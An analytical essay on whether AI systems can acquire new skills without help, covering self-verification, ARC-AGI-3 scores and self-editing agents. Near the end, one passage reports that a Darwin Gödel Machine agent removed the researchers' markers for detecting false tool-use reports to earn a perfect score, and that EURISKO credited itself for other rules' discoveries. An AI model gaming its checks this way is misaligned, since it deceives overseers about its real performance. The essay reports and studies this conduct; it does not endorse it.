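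Making good practice material is hard because it takes planning. Suppose eight different rules for handling lists would fit everything the model has seen. Testing the rules one at a time could take seven programs, but three are enough if each program rules out half of the remaining rules. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current agents lack this kind of planning. An agent may try many things and add the results to its input, but it doesn't choose the experiment that would teach it most.

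Amayuelas and colleagues also separate what an agent learns from its surroundings from what it already knew. If the in-house language closely resembled Python, a model could write good programs in it on the first day without learning anything.

Storing a lesson is also a skill. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports a test in which agents received written instructions for performing tasks. Instructions written by people raised the agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference.

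Training the lesson into the weights causes a different problem. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts and then trained them on changed versions. The models gave the new answer to open questions but still accepted the old answer as correct when asked to check it. A model that learned a new version of the in-house language this way might still approve programs written for the old one.

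### Why the last missing step matters so much

A loop fails if any step is missing, and it nearly always fails if one step is very weak. If a system succeeds at six of the seven steps 95% of the time but at the other only 5% of the time, it completes the loop in about 4% of its attempts. Perfecting the six strong steps would raise this only to 5%, but raising the weak step to 95% would bring it to 70%. A developer could therefore improve most of a system for years with little effect on how well it learns without help, and then see a large effect from one further improvement.

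People already train models to read error messages, write tests and keep useful notes, and these tasks are also parts of the loop by which a model could learn without help. This is probably the best reason to think that covering more tasks could lead to such learning. But it matters which tasks a model can do, rather than how many, because a thousand more skills in translation and trivia would not make up for being unable to check a program.

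In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, janus called whether a given technique can amplify a model "the most important binary task". A technique such as voting can suddenly start to work. Suppose a scaffold asks a model the same yes-or-no question 1,001 times and takes the majority answer. If each answer independently has a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right less than once in 1,000 times. At 55%, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time.

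Real models repeat their mistakes, so voting helps them much less than this. But *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the majority answer was still more accurate than a single answer on three sets of test problems.

nostalgebraist replied to another commenter that an ability that seems to switch on has usually been improving for some time before anyone notices. Both points hold in the voting example. The method starts to work abruptly, but anyone tracking the accuracy of single answers could see it approaching 50%. janus also thought that people could watch a model getting closer to the point where amplification works, but that judging how close it was would take a detailed understanding of the technique.

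### Jumps to universality

The physicist David Deutsch describes a different kind of jump, in which adding one feature makes a system's range unlimited. In one of his examples, people who need new symbols to write larger numbers eventually run out of them. Once a digit's position determines its value, ten digits are enough to write any whole number. Similarly, a computer with a small set of basic instructions can run any program if it has enough memory and time. By analogy, a system that can form ideas, test them and build on the results may need no further abilities to learn everything else.

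This argument fits the comparison with freezing water well, but it leaves out computing time. At 10,000 operations per second, a 1950s computer would take about a year to produce one token of GPT-3's output, even with enough memory to hold the model. Real computers also have limited memory, so the range of programs they can run grows gradually as memory is added. A language model connected to an ordinary computer is already part of a universal machine in Deutsch's sense, but this has not been enough for such models to teach themselves everything.

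The mathematician John von Neumann proposed a critical size for machines that build other machines. Below it, each machine can make only simpler ones. Above it, machines can make more complex ones, and the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*).

Zhang and colleagues suggest that introspection plays a similar role for language models. They define introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own workings and evaluate possible changes to them. They build on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain and use a complete description of itself. They find no evidence that current models have this ability in full.

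The theorem shows that such programs can exist, but it doesn't show that a learner has to be one. People learn languages without a description of their own neurons, and a model could learn the in-house language without a description of its weights. Introspection might matter more for a system that redesigns itself completely.

### A simple model of a learning threshold

The arithmetic of a threshold is easier to see in a simple model, which is an illustration rather than a tested theory. Suppose a system starts with S skills, and each skill lets it learn R more without help. The first round of learning adds RS skills, the next adds R²S, and so on. If R is below 1, the total is

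S + RS + R²S + … = S / (1 − R).

If R is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until there is nothing left to learn. The table gives the number of skills as a multiple of S:

| R | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 64 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 11.6 | 173 | no limit |

A smooth rise in R therefore causes an abrupt change in the eventual outcome. Suppose developers raise R by 0.01 a month, starting at 0.5. The eventual total grows from 2S to 10S over the first 40 months and from 10S to 100S over the next nine, then has no limit a month later, when R reaches 1.

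The growing multiplier gives researchers some warning, because its reciprocal, 1 − R, falls in a straight line as R rises steadily. If successive tests gave multipliers of 2, 2.5, 3.3 and 5, the reciprocals would be 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and researchers could estimate when the line would reach zero. But they would have to measure what the system learned without help, and few tests of language models do. They would get no warning if engineers added a missing step, such as lasting memory, and R jumped from nearly zero to above 1.

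The change would be hard to see as it happened. After ten rounds, a system with R = 1.01 has only about 10% more skills than one with R = 0.99. How soon the gap becomes obvious depends on how long a round takes. With R at 1.1, the number of new skills per round doubles about every seven rounds, which is a week if a round takes a day, or seven years if it takes a year.

In this model, the threshold doesn't depend on S, the number of starting skills. Doubling S doubles the total but leaves R unchanged. The threshold hypothesis therefore needs a further assumption, that R rises as a system covers more tasks. That could happen if the new tasks include steps in the learning loop where the system was weak, or if the system can combine skills, since more skills allow more combinations. Without such a link, a system could have millions of skills and still learn few new ones on its own.

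Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement about AI research. Christiano expected AI to get continuously better at making further AI progress without human input. Yudkowsky thought progress would take off at some level, as it did with human ancestors. Both views fit the model, because R can rise continuously and still pass 1. They could still disagree about how long R would stay just below 1 and how much a system could do during that time.

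### Why R might stay below 1

R probably varies by field, partly because some tasks are easier to verify than others. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 work on emergent abilities, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's rule* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for training have answers that everyone agrees on, and checks that are quick, accurate and easy to run in large numbers. It also helps if the checks can rank answers by quality, not just pass or fail them.

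Wei expects AI to be much better at some tasks than at others because tasks differ in how hard their answers are to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. For example, it would take years to test the claim that a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy.

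People can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or tests. But if they have to do this for every new skill, the system is not learning on its own.

Fast progress in one field could still spread. Suppose each new coding skill leads to 1.1 more coding skills, while each new skill elsewhere leads to only 0.5 more in its own field. If nothing carried over, the number of skills outside coding would only double. But if each coding skill also led to 0.1 skills elsewhere, those fields would keep growing, and would eventually gain about one new skill for every six in coding. So whether the change is general may depend more on how much learning carries over from fields that already have a good verifier than on finding one for every field.

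R might also fall as a system learns the easy skills and has only hard ones left. If R starts at 1.2 and drops by 2% each round, the system learns more each round for the first ten rounds, then less and less, and ends with about 40 times as many skills as it started with. During the first ten rounds, an observer could easily mistake this enormous but limited gain for unlimited growth. Better learning methods would raise R, so the outcome depends on whether methods improve faster than the remaining skills get harder.

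People can do the steps that a system can't, so most of the benefits may arrive before it can learn alone. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first and is already valuable. In the example, an engineer might choose what the model should learn and check its notes once a week, while the model does the rest. If the engineer's share of the work falls from half to a tenth, the same staff can supervise five times as much learning. Removing the engineer altogether would still matter, but the company would already have seen large gains.

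Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the work they surveyed was of this mixed kind, with automatic checks during the process and people auditing the results. This is a reason to expect gradual benefits, but it doesn't show that systems will never do the remaining steps. People may also stop noticing how much they still contribute as their part gets smaller.

### Can a model check its own work?

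A model that is no better at judging answers than at producing them can't learn much from its own judgement. But there is good reason to think judging is often easier. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares reasoning to finding a path through a network of valid steps. With three options at each step, there are about 3.5 billion possible 20-step paths, but checking a proposed 20-step proof means checking only those 20 steps.

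*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) supports this. It found that smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones at judging proofs of competition problems, though they were less consistent when they judged the same proof again.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models gain from checking themselves. A model answers the same question many times, judges its answers and keeps the ones it accepts. The generation-verification gap is the difference in accuracy between the answers it keeps and all the answers it gave. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the model accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

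gap = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p.

Suppose 60% of the answers are right, and the model accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. About 73% of the answers it keeps are right, a gap of 13 percentage points from the original 60%. If it accepted 90% of the wrong ones too, the gap would be zero, because its judgement would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A positive gap lets a model improve by training on the answers it accepts. If a and b stayed the same in the example, accuracy would rise from 60% to 73%, then to 83% and 90%. But Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank to about zero within a few rounds. The answers also became less varied, which left less to choose from. The gap probably also shrank because more and more of the remaining errors were ones the model couldn't recognise.

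Researchers tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, giving each model every mathematics problem 128 times. Some of the smallest models could solve some of the problems but gained nothing from almost any method of checking their own answers. Among larger models, when the checking method was suitable, self-checking eliminated a larger share of the remaining errors in those pretrained with more computation. This is fairly good evidence that a model needs some minimum ability before it can learn from its own judgement. But the larger models stopped improving about as quickly as the smaller ones, so scale did not make the improvement self-sustaining, at least in these models from 2024 and earlier.

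The gap also depends on what the model is checking. Davidson and colleagues distinguish between facts, computations and matters of taste. For facts, they found that models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and that more training on the fact usually closed the gap. With too little training, the models could do neither. A model can't work out just by thinking whether the in-house language counts list positions from zero or one. It has to run a program or find an old one that shows the answer.

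A model's errors in checking are also related to its errors in answering. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it was the model's own, by a factor of between 2.32 and 8.53. At those ratios, a model that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own. The same misunderstanding can lead a model to give a wrong answer and then approve it.

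Another model can catch some of these errors, but an outside check is usually more reliable. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers highest, followed by tests that run code, models trained or prompted to judge, and a model's own confidence. They observe that systems improve themselves most convincingly where they have better checks, but they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

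They also describe an experiment in which models criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. When they received a single outside check in the third round, they began adding new information again. A system that teaches itself may therefore need outside information only occasionally, but nobody has established how little is enough.

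### Does choosing what to learn come with competence?

A model could be good at every other step and still never decide to learn anything. Whether a model can choose worthwhile goals when asked is a separate question from whether it will do so unprompted.

Part of the ability to learn without help probably comes with general competence. A model that understands programming can identify lists as something to learn about before writing a sorting program. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used such judgements when one copy of a model set practice problems for another. Without guidance, the problems became needlessly complicated and stopped being useful. Training worked better when the model judged which problems would help. But the researchers had already chosen the overall goal of proving theorems.

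Choosing among open-ended goals seems to be different. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, players chose which of six potions to try to make and then guessed its recipe. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions and two new ones whose recipes players could work out from the others. Nobody had offered the players anything extra for learning the recipes.

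People gradually explored and learned a range of recipes. Most of the models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either kept making one potion they had worked out or did surprisingly badly. Asking them to reason step by step helped only a little. These models could outperform most people on many exams, so the result is evidence that competence doesn't automatically bring a tendency to explore. It is weaker evidence that the models couldn't explore, because repeating a known recipe makes sense if the aim is to succeed as often as possible. Developers usually train models to succeed at the task in front of them.

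Experiments that leave models alone don't settle whether self-direction can arise without instruction. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) assigned its agents no task but instructed them that they "must proactively choose what to explore". A program also restarted them after every response and gave them a lasting memory.

Developers can also train self-direction by rewarding it, but the choice of reward matters. An agent rewarded for being surprised may watch random static on a television forever, because it can never predict the next image. Amayuelas and colleagues describe a better method, long used in research on artificial curiosity, that rewards the agent for improving its predictions. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, which it can't get better at predicting, or for repeating what it has already mastered.

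It is harder to reward a model for recognising what is worth knowing. Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a proposed research direction from coming up with one or noticing that the current one is no longer worth pursuing. Researchers can test the first ability, and on a set of 1,099 research proposals, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about whether the proposals were sound. The other two are harder to test, because a system can answer every question correctly and still be working on the wrong questions.

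*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) distinguishes planning that an agent does for itself from planning that a human-built program imposes on it. This is a more useful test of self-direction than whether the original motivation came from people, because humans didn't choose to be curious either, and their learning still counts as self-directed. A model's learning could also count if it received one general instruction to learn whatever its work required, then found its own gaps and chose its own goals. It would not count if engineers had to supply new goals each time the model finished the last ones.

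## Can today's models acquire new skills on their own?

Language models can now learn to play a simple video game they have never seen, without anyone telling them the rules or the goal. At the start of 2026 they could hardly do this. What a model learns this way normally disappears when the game ends. But researchers have built systems that make lasting changes to themselves, by training on their own output or editing their own code.

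### A test with no instructions

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and has up to seven controls, but isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried to make each one unlike existing games and unlike the others. Models receive the grid as text. The official prompt tells them only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to format a reply.

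When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%, while humans could solve every game. Ten members of the public had tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Many individuals still failed, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

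The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

up to a limit slightly above 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. The testers stop a model once it has used five times as many. Players must finish each level to reach the next, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

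### Was the rise a jump?

These are scores on private games under the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
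| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The spring figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figures come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the September model a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

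The progress was fast, but less sudden than it looks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports scores in between, including about 20% for Anthropic's earlier Fable models. The scoring also makes the rise steeper. A model that is as efficient as a person on every level it solves, and has a 10% chance of solving each of five levels, would score 0.8% on average. If that chance rose to 50%, its average score would be 12%, and at 90% it would be 69%. As with the multi-step tasks discussed earlier, steady improvement on individual levels produces a late, steep rise in the total score.

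The ratio of points won to points missed grew about twentyfold from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and about twentyfold again from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. On this scale, the second increase, which impressed ARC Prize, was no larger than the first, which had left the score below 8%. This is a rough comparison, and three models can't establish a trend.

ARC Prize found that models' performance on individual games was close to all-or-nothing. A model that understood a game usually played it about as efficiently as a person, while one that didn't understand it made no progress. ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need far more trial and error than people. GPT-6 Astra, in its most favourable setup, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

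Models did not all gain this ability at the same time. ARC Prize's *Results* lists two autumn models that scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, an older test that uses fixed puzzles instead of games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%. On the games, Sonnet scored 72% and Inkling scored under 3%. The list mixes different setups, which may account for some of the gap. Still, a model that is very good at puzzles can evidently be very bad at finding out how an unfamiliar game works.

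### How much did people supply?

Part of the rise came from giving models a better memory. OpenAI found that the original setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew long, the setup also deleted the oldest moves. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

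ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It now reports scores both with and without such settings. With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra's best result on the private games rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100%. On its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with these features and 35.2% without them. Storing what it had learned was evidently the weak step in its learning loop, and engineers could fix that without changing the model.

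People can also supply a method of learning. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., July 2026) introduced a scaffold called Schema, which makes a model write down a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, using the same weights that had scored 13.3% in the official setup. The 95.4% is slightly inflated because the team reran the games that had gone badly and kept the better result.

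Other scaffolds have worked on some games and not on others. In early trials by the ARC Prize Foundation, one scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0 on another.

By September, models were doing more of this work themselves. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and a script to compare its predictions with what happened. Schema's designers had prescribed much the same procedure for the July models.

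This kind of learning also does not require the largest models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.6% on a competition's public leaderboard, using a compressed open model on a single graphics card with no internet access. It learned each game only through its input and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.6%. But Frieder attributes the agent's performance to many separate choices people made about its design and training.

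### Did developers train for the test?

Some of the improvement may have come from practice on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation explains how a developer could provide such practice. A model generates new tasks in the style of a test and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful attempts. After millions of tasks, the training covers the subject so thoroughly that the model has little left to work out for itself.

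The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained neither the numbering nor the name of the test.

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so there was reason to suspect that the model had been trained for that format. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 roughly tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

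Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad game could be an isolated failure. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested. Most likely, training on similar games helped a lot with ARC-AGI-3 and somewhat with other unfamiliar games. That would still be progress in learning from experience, but people would have directed the training that produced it.

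Models are also less consistent than their best scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy but that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. A system with a 97% chance of passing each of five independent trials would also pass all five about 86% of the time.

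Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and further reasoning helped much less with these than with errors about text. ARC-AGI-3 largely avoids this weakness by giving models the grid as text. Its games also reveal many mistakes quickly, whereas a system learning unaided over several months might base later learning on an early error.

### Writing one's own training material

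The game-playing agents kept their lessons in their input and in files. Several other systems change the weights.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that teaches a model to write its own study notes. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of the passage's implications. A program then trains a copy of the model on those notes and tests the copy with questions about the passage, without showing it the text. The program rewards the model for notes that lead to better answers, so the model gradually learns to write notes that work better as training data.

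A model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered 32.7% of questions about new passages before studying them. After it had learned to write study notes and trained on its own notes about the passages, it answered 47.0% correctly. Training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, brought it to 46.3%. The model's skill at writing notes therefore carried over to passages it had not seen while learning that skill. But people chose the passages, wrote the questions and designed the procedure, and rounds of reinforcement learning after the second added progressively less.

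*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, did without human-written problems. One model both sets short programming puzzles and solves them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. An interpreter runs the code to check the answer. The model earns nothing for setting a puzzle that it always solves or never solves. For any other puzzle, the reward is

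1 − (share of attempts that succeed).

A puzzle the model solves once in eight attempts scores 0.875, and one it solves seven times in eight scores 0.125. This scoring keeps the practice difficult but possible.

A coding model with 7 billion parameters improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests after this training. It also improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, which it had not practised for. Larger models gained more, while one with 3 billion parameters seemed to level off after about 200 training steps. This is some of the best evidence that practising on problems a model makes for itself in one field can help in another. However, people had set the three kinds of puzzle, the reward and the verifier, so the system could not switch to studying something else.

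A 2026 method called Self-Rewriting lets a model edit its weights directly. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese-language survey of self-improving AI, reports that one fairly large model improved over several rounds on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. Song and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when models checked their own answers. However, results on mathematics are weak evidence about learning in general.

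### Editing one's own code

Letting an agent change its scaffold is easier, because a bad edit can be undone and nobody has to retrain the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with a simple coding agent built around a model with frozen weights. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, examines some of the tasks that agent failed, and has it propose and make a change to its own code. It then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Keeping the weaker versions matters because an edit that looks unpromising may lead to a good one later.

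After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems from SWE-bench, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The edits included better tools for viewing and changing files, and a way to make several attempts and choose among them. The improved scaffold also helped when the researchers used it with a different language model. People chose the tests, the original model and the rule for picking which agent to modify next, and the system could not change any of them.

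AIDE² applies the same idea to agents that do AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had an agent propose changes to its own code, test the modified versions on research tasks, and keep those that did best on evaluations hidden from it. Each accepted version made the next round of edits. In eight days without human intervention, the agent found seven successive improvements, including a new way of searching for solutions and better ways to compress and manage its growing memory. The gains carried over to tasks and fields it had not encountered during the run. Huxiu reports that the final agent matched or beat one that engineers had refined by hand.

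Testing every version of an agent is expensive. ELITE, from November 2026, makes several edits to the same parent agent, reads the resulting code and merges the parts that fit together, without running the agents on tasks to pick a winner. According to Huxiu, it came close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's result on a harder version of SWE-bench in much less time, and did well on two other coding tests without further changes. People still used outside tests to evaluate the final agent.

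These systems depend heavily on whoever controls the tests. When researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run their tools, one version removed the markers that the researchers used to detect false reports. It got a perfect score without solving the problem. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) describes an older example from EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981 to invent and evaluate its own rules. One rule earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful. Hidden evaluations, as in AIDE², make such cheating harder, and Huxiu reports that AIDE²'s agents cheated less after the run than before it, though they did not stop altogether.

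None of these agents changes how its underlying model learns. Huxiu reports that on AI4AI-Bench, a test of whether AI systems can improve other AI systems, most agents did not change the core learning algorithm.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after such training. Each model had many attempts at a problem, and a single success was enough. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

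1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had enough attempts. Suppose an original model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 90% of the time and the other two never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10% to 72%, but with 256 attempts per problem it now solves eight problems instead of ten. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good solutions more likely without extending the range of problems the models could solve, and had often narrowed that range.

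Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that an original model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, especially when it has hundreds of tries. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage on several sets of problems. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that it reliably solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts they gave it.

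In a more controlled experiment, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. The model learned to handle longer combinations it had not practised. Training on single operations alone did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a new skill, at least when the model already has the component skills and practises combining them.

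The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an ability. If it means doing a task reliably, a model that translates one sentence in a hundred correctly lacks the ability to translate, and reinforcement learning clearly adds abilities. If it means having any chance of success, the question becomes nearly meaningless for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has some chance of completing a 1,000-step proof, but it would need about 10^46 attempts on average.

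The main limit on unaided learning is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at it, there is less than a 2% chance that any of them succeeds. So training works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time. Combining skills can bring harder problems within reach, as can a well-chosen series of practice problems, which is why *Absolute Zero* rewards a model for proposing puzzles that are hard but not impossible.

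### Keeping the old skills

Training a network on something new can erase what it learned before. Researchers have known about this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. The same weights support many skills, and when training adjusts them to fit new examples, nothing in the process preserves skills those examples don't use. The same forgetting happened in SEAL, where the model's answers about earlier passages got worse as it was trained on new ones.

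Learning new facts can make a model lose much of what it knew, but the loss depends on the training method. Jessy Lin and colleagues, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), taught a model new facts and retested it on Natural Questions. After ordinary training, its score fell by 89%. When they instead stored the facts in a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most relevant to the new material, the model learned the facts equally well and its score fell by only 11%. Still, a model that lost 11% with every batch of new facts would have lost about 69% after ten batches.

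Reinforcement learning seems to damage a model's existing skills less than training on written examples does. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that, for the same gain on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old skills. How much a model forgot depended mainly on how far the new training had shifted its typical outputs. Reinforcement learning works from answers the model already gives, so it tends to shift its outputs less. Yue and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning stays close to what the model can already do, but this tendency also helps protect the model's existing abilities.

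Developers can also mix old training data with the new, which takes more computation, or leave the weights alone and store lessons as text. A system can learn what to store. Huxiu describes a 2026 method, Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning, in which one part of an agent does a task, another draws lessons from it and a third edits a handbook for later tasks. Training rewards the last two parts according to how much the handbook helps on those later tasks. Keeping the lessons in a handbook avoids the forgetting that can happen when new training changes the weights.

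### How the evidence scores on the four tests

The evidence that models can acquire new skills across different fields is much better than it was a year ago. In its account of ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that reasoning models could automate only fields where they had enough knowledge and exact feedback. ARC-AGI-3's games provide little of either, yet models now learn them as efficiently as people do. But the games all share one format, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ordinary work is messier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

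The systems described here direct only part of their own learning. They can find a game's hidden goal, set their own practice puzzles and choose which part of their code to change, but in each case people chose the field and decided what counted as success. None of them identified a skill it lacked outside that field and then tried to learn it.

Agents that edit their own code show the clearest retention, since the new version starts every later task with the improvements in place. Training the weights also produces lasting gains, but at some risk to older skills. The most impressive learning was by GPT-6 Astra in an unfamiliar game, but none of it remains in the model's weights when the game ends.

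The evidence that improvements compound is the weakest. Jenny Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent made all the edits, so improved agents never modified themselves. This version solved 39% of the software problems, compared with 50% for the standard version. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements, which is plausible because editing an agent is a programming task. But a full run cost around $22,000, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison many times. The advantage also may not extend beyond programming.

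In September 2026, Huxiu found no public proof that any self-improving system had become better at producing the next improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that nobody has yet built a complete mechanism for turning progress on research tasks into lasting gains in research ability. A direct test would give the first and last versions of a system the same budget and ask each to improve a third agent. The gains would be compounding if the last version consistently did better and its advantage kept growing from one generation to the next.

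## Was it scale that brought the gains since GPT-3?

According to the threshold hypothesis, the gains came from scale. GPT-3 fits that view well, because OpenAI built it mostly by applying an existing method at a larger scale. Since then, developers have made pretraining runs much larger, but they have also improved the data, trained models to follow instructions, added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, let models reason for longer and connected them to tools. If most of the gains came from these other changes, a graph of ability against scale is a poor guide to future gains.

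### Dividing the credit

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to divide the credit statistically. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training computation C and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exams. They then fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period effect + company effect + remainder,

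where y is the share of questions a model gets right. The period effect captures improvements in method that the whole field shared, and the company effect captures a developer's own methods.

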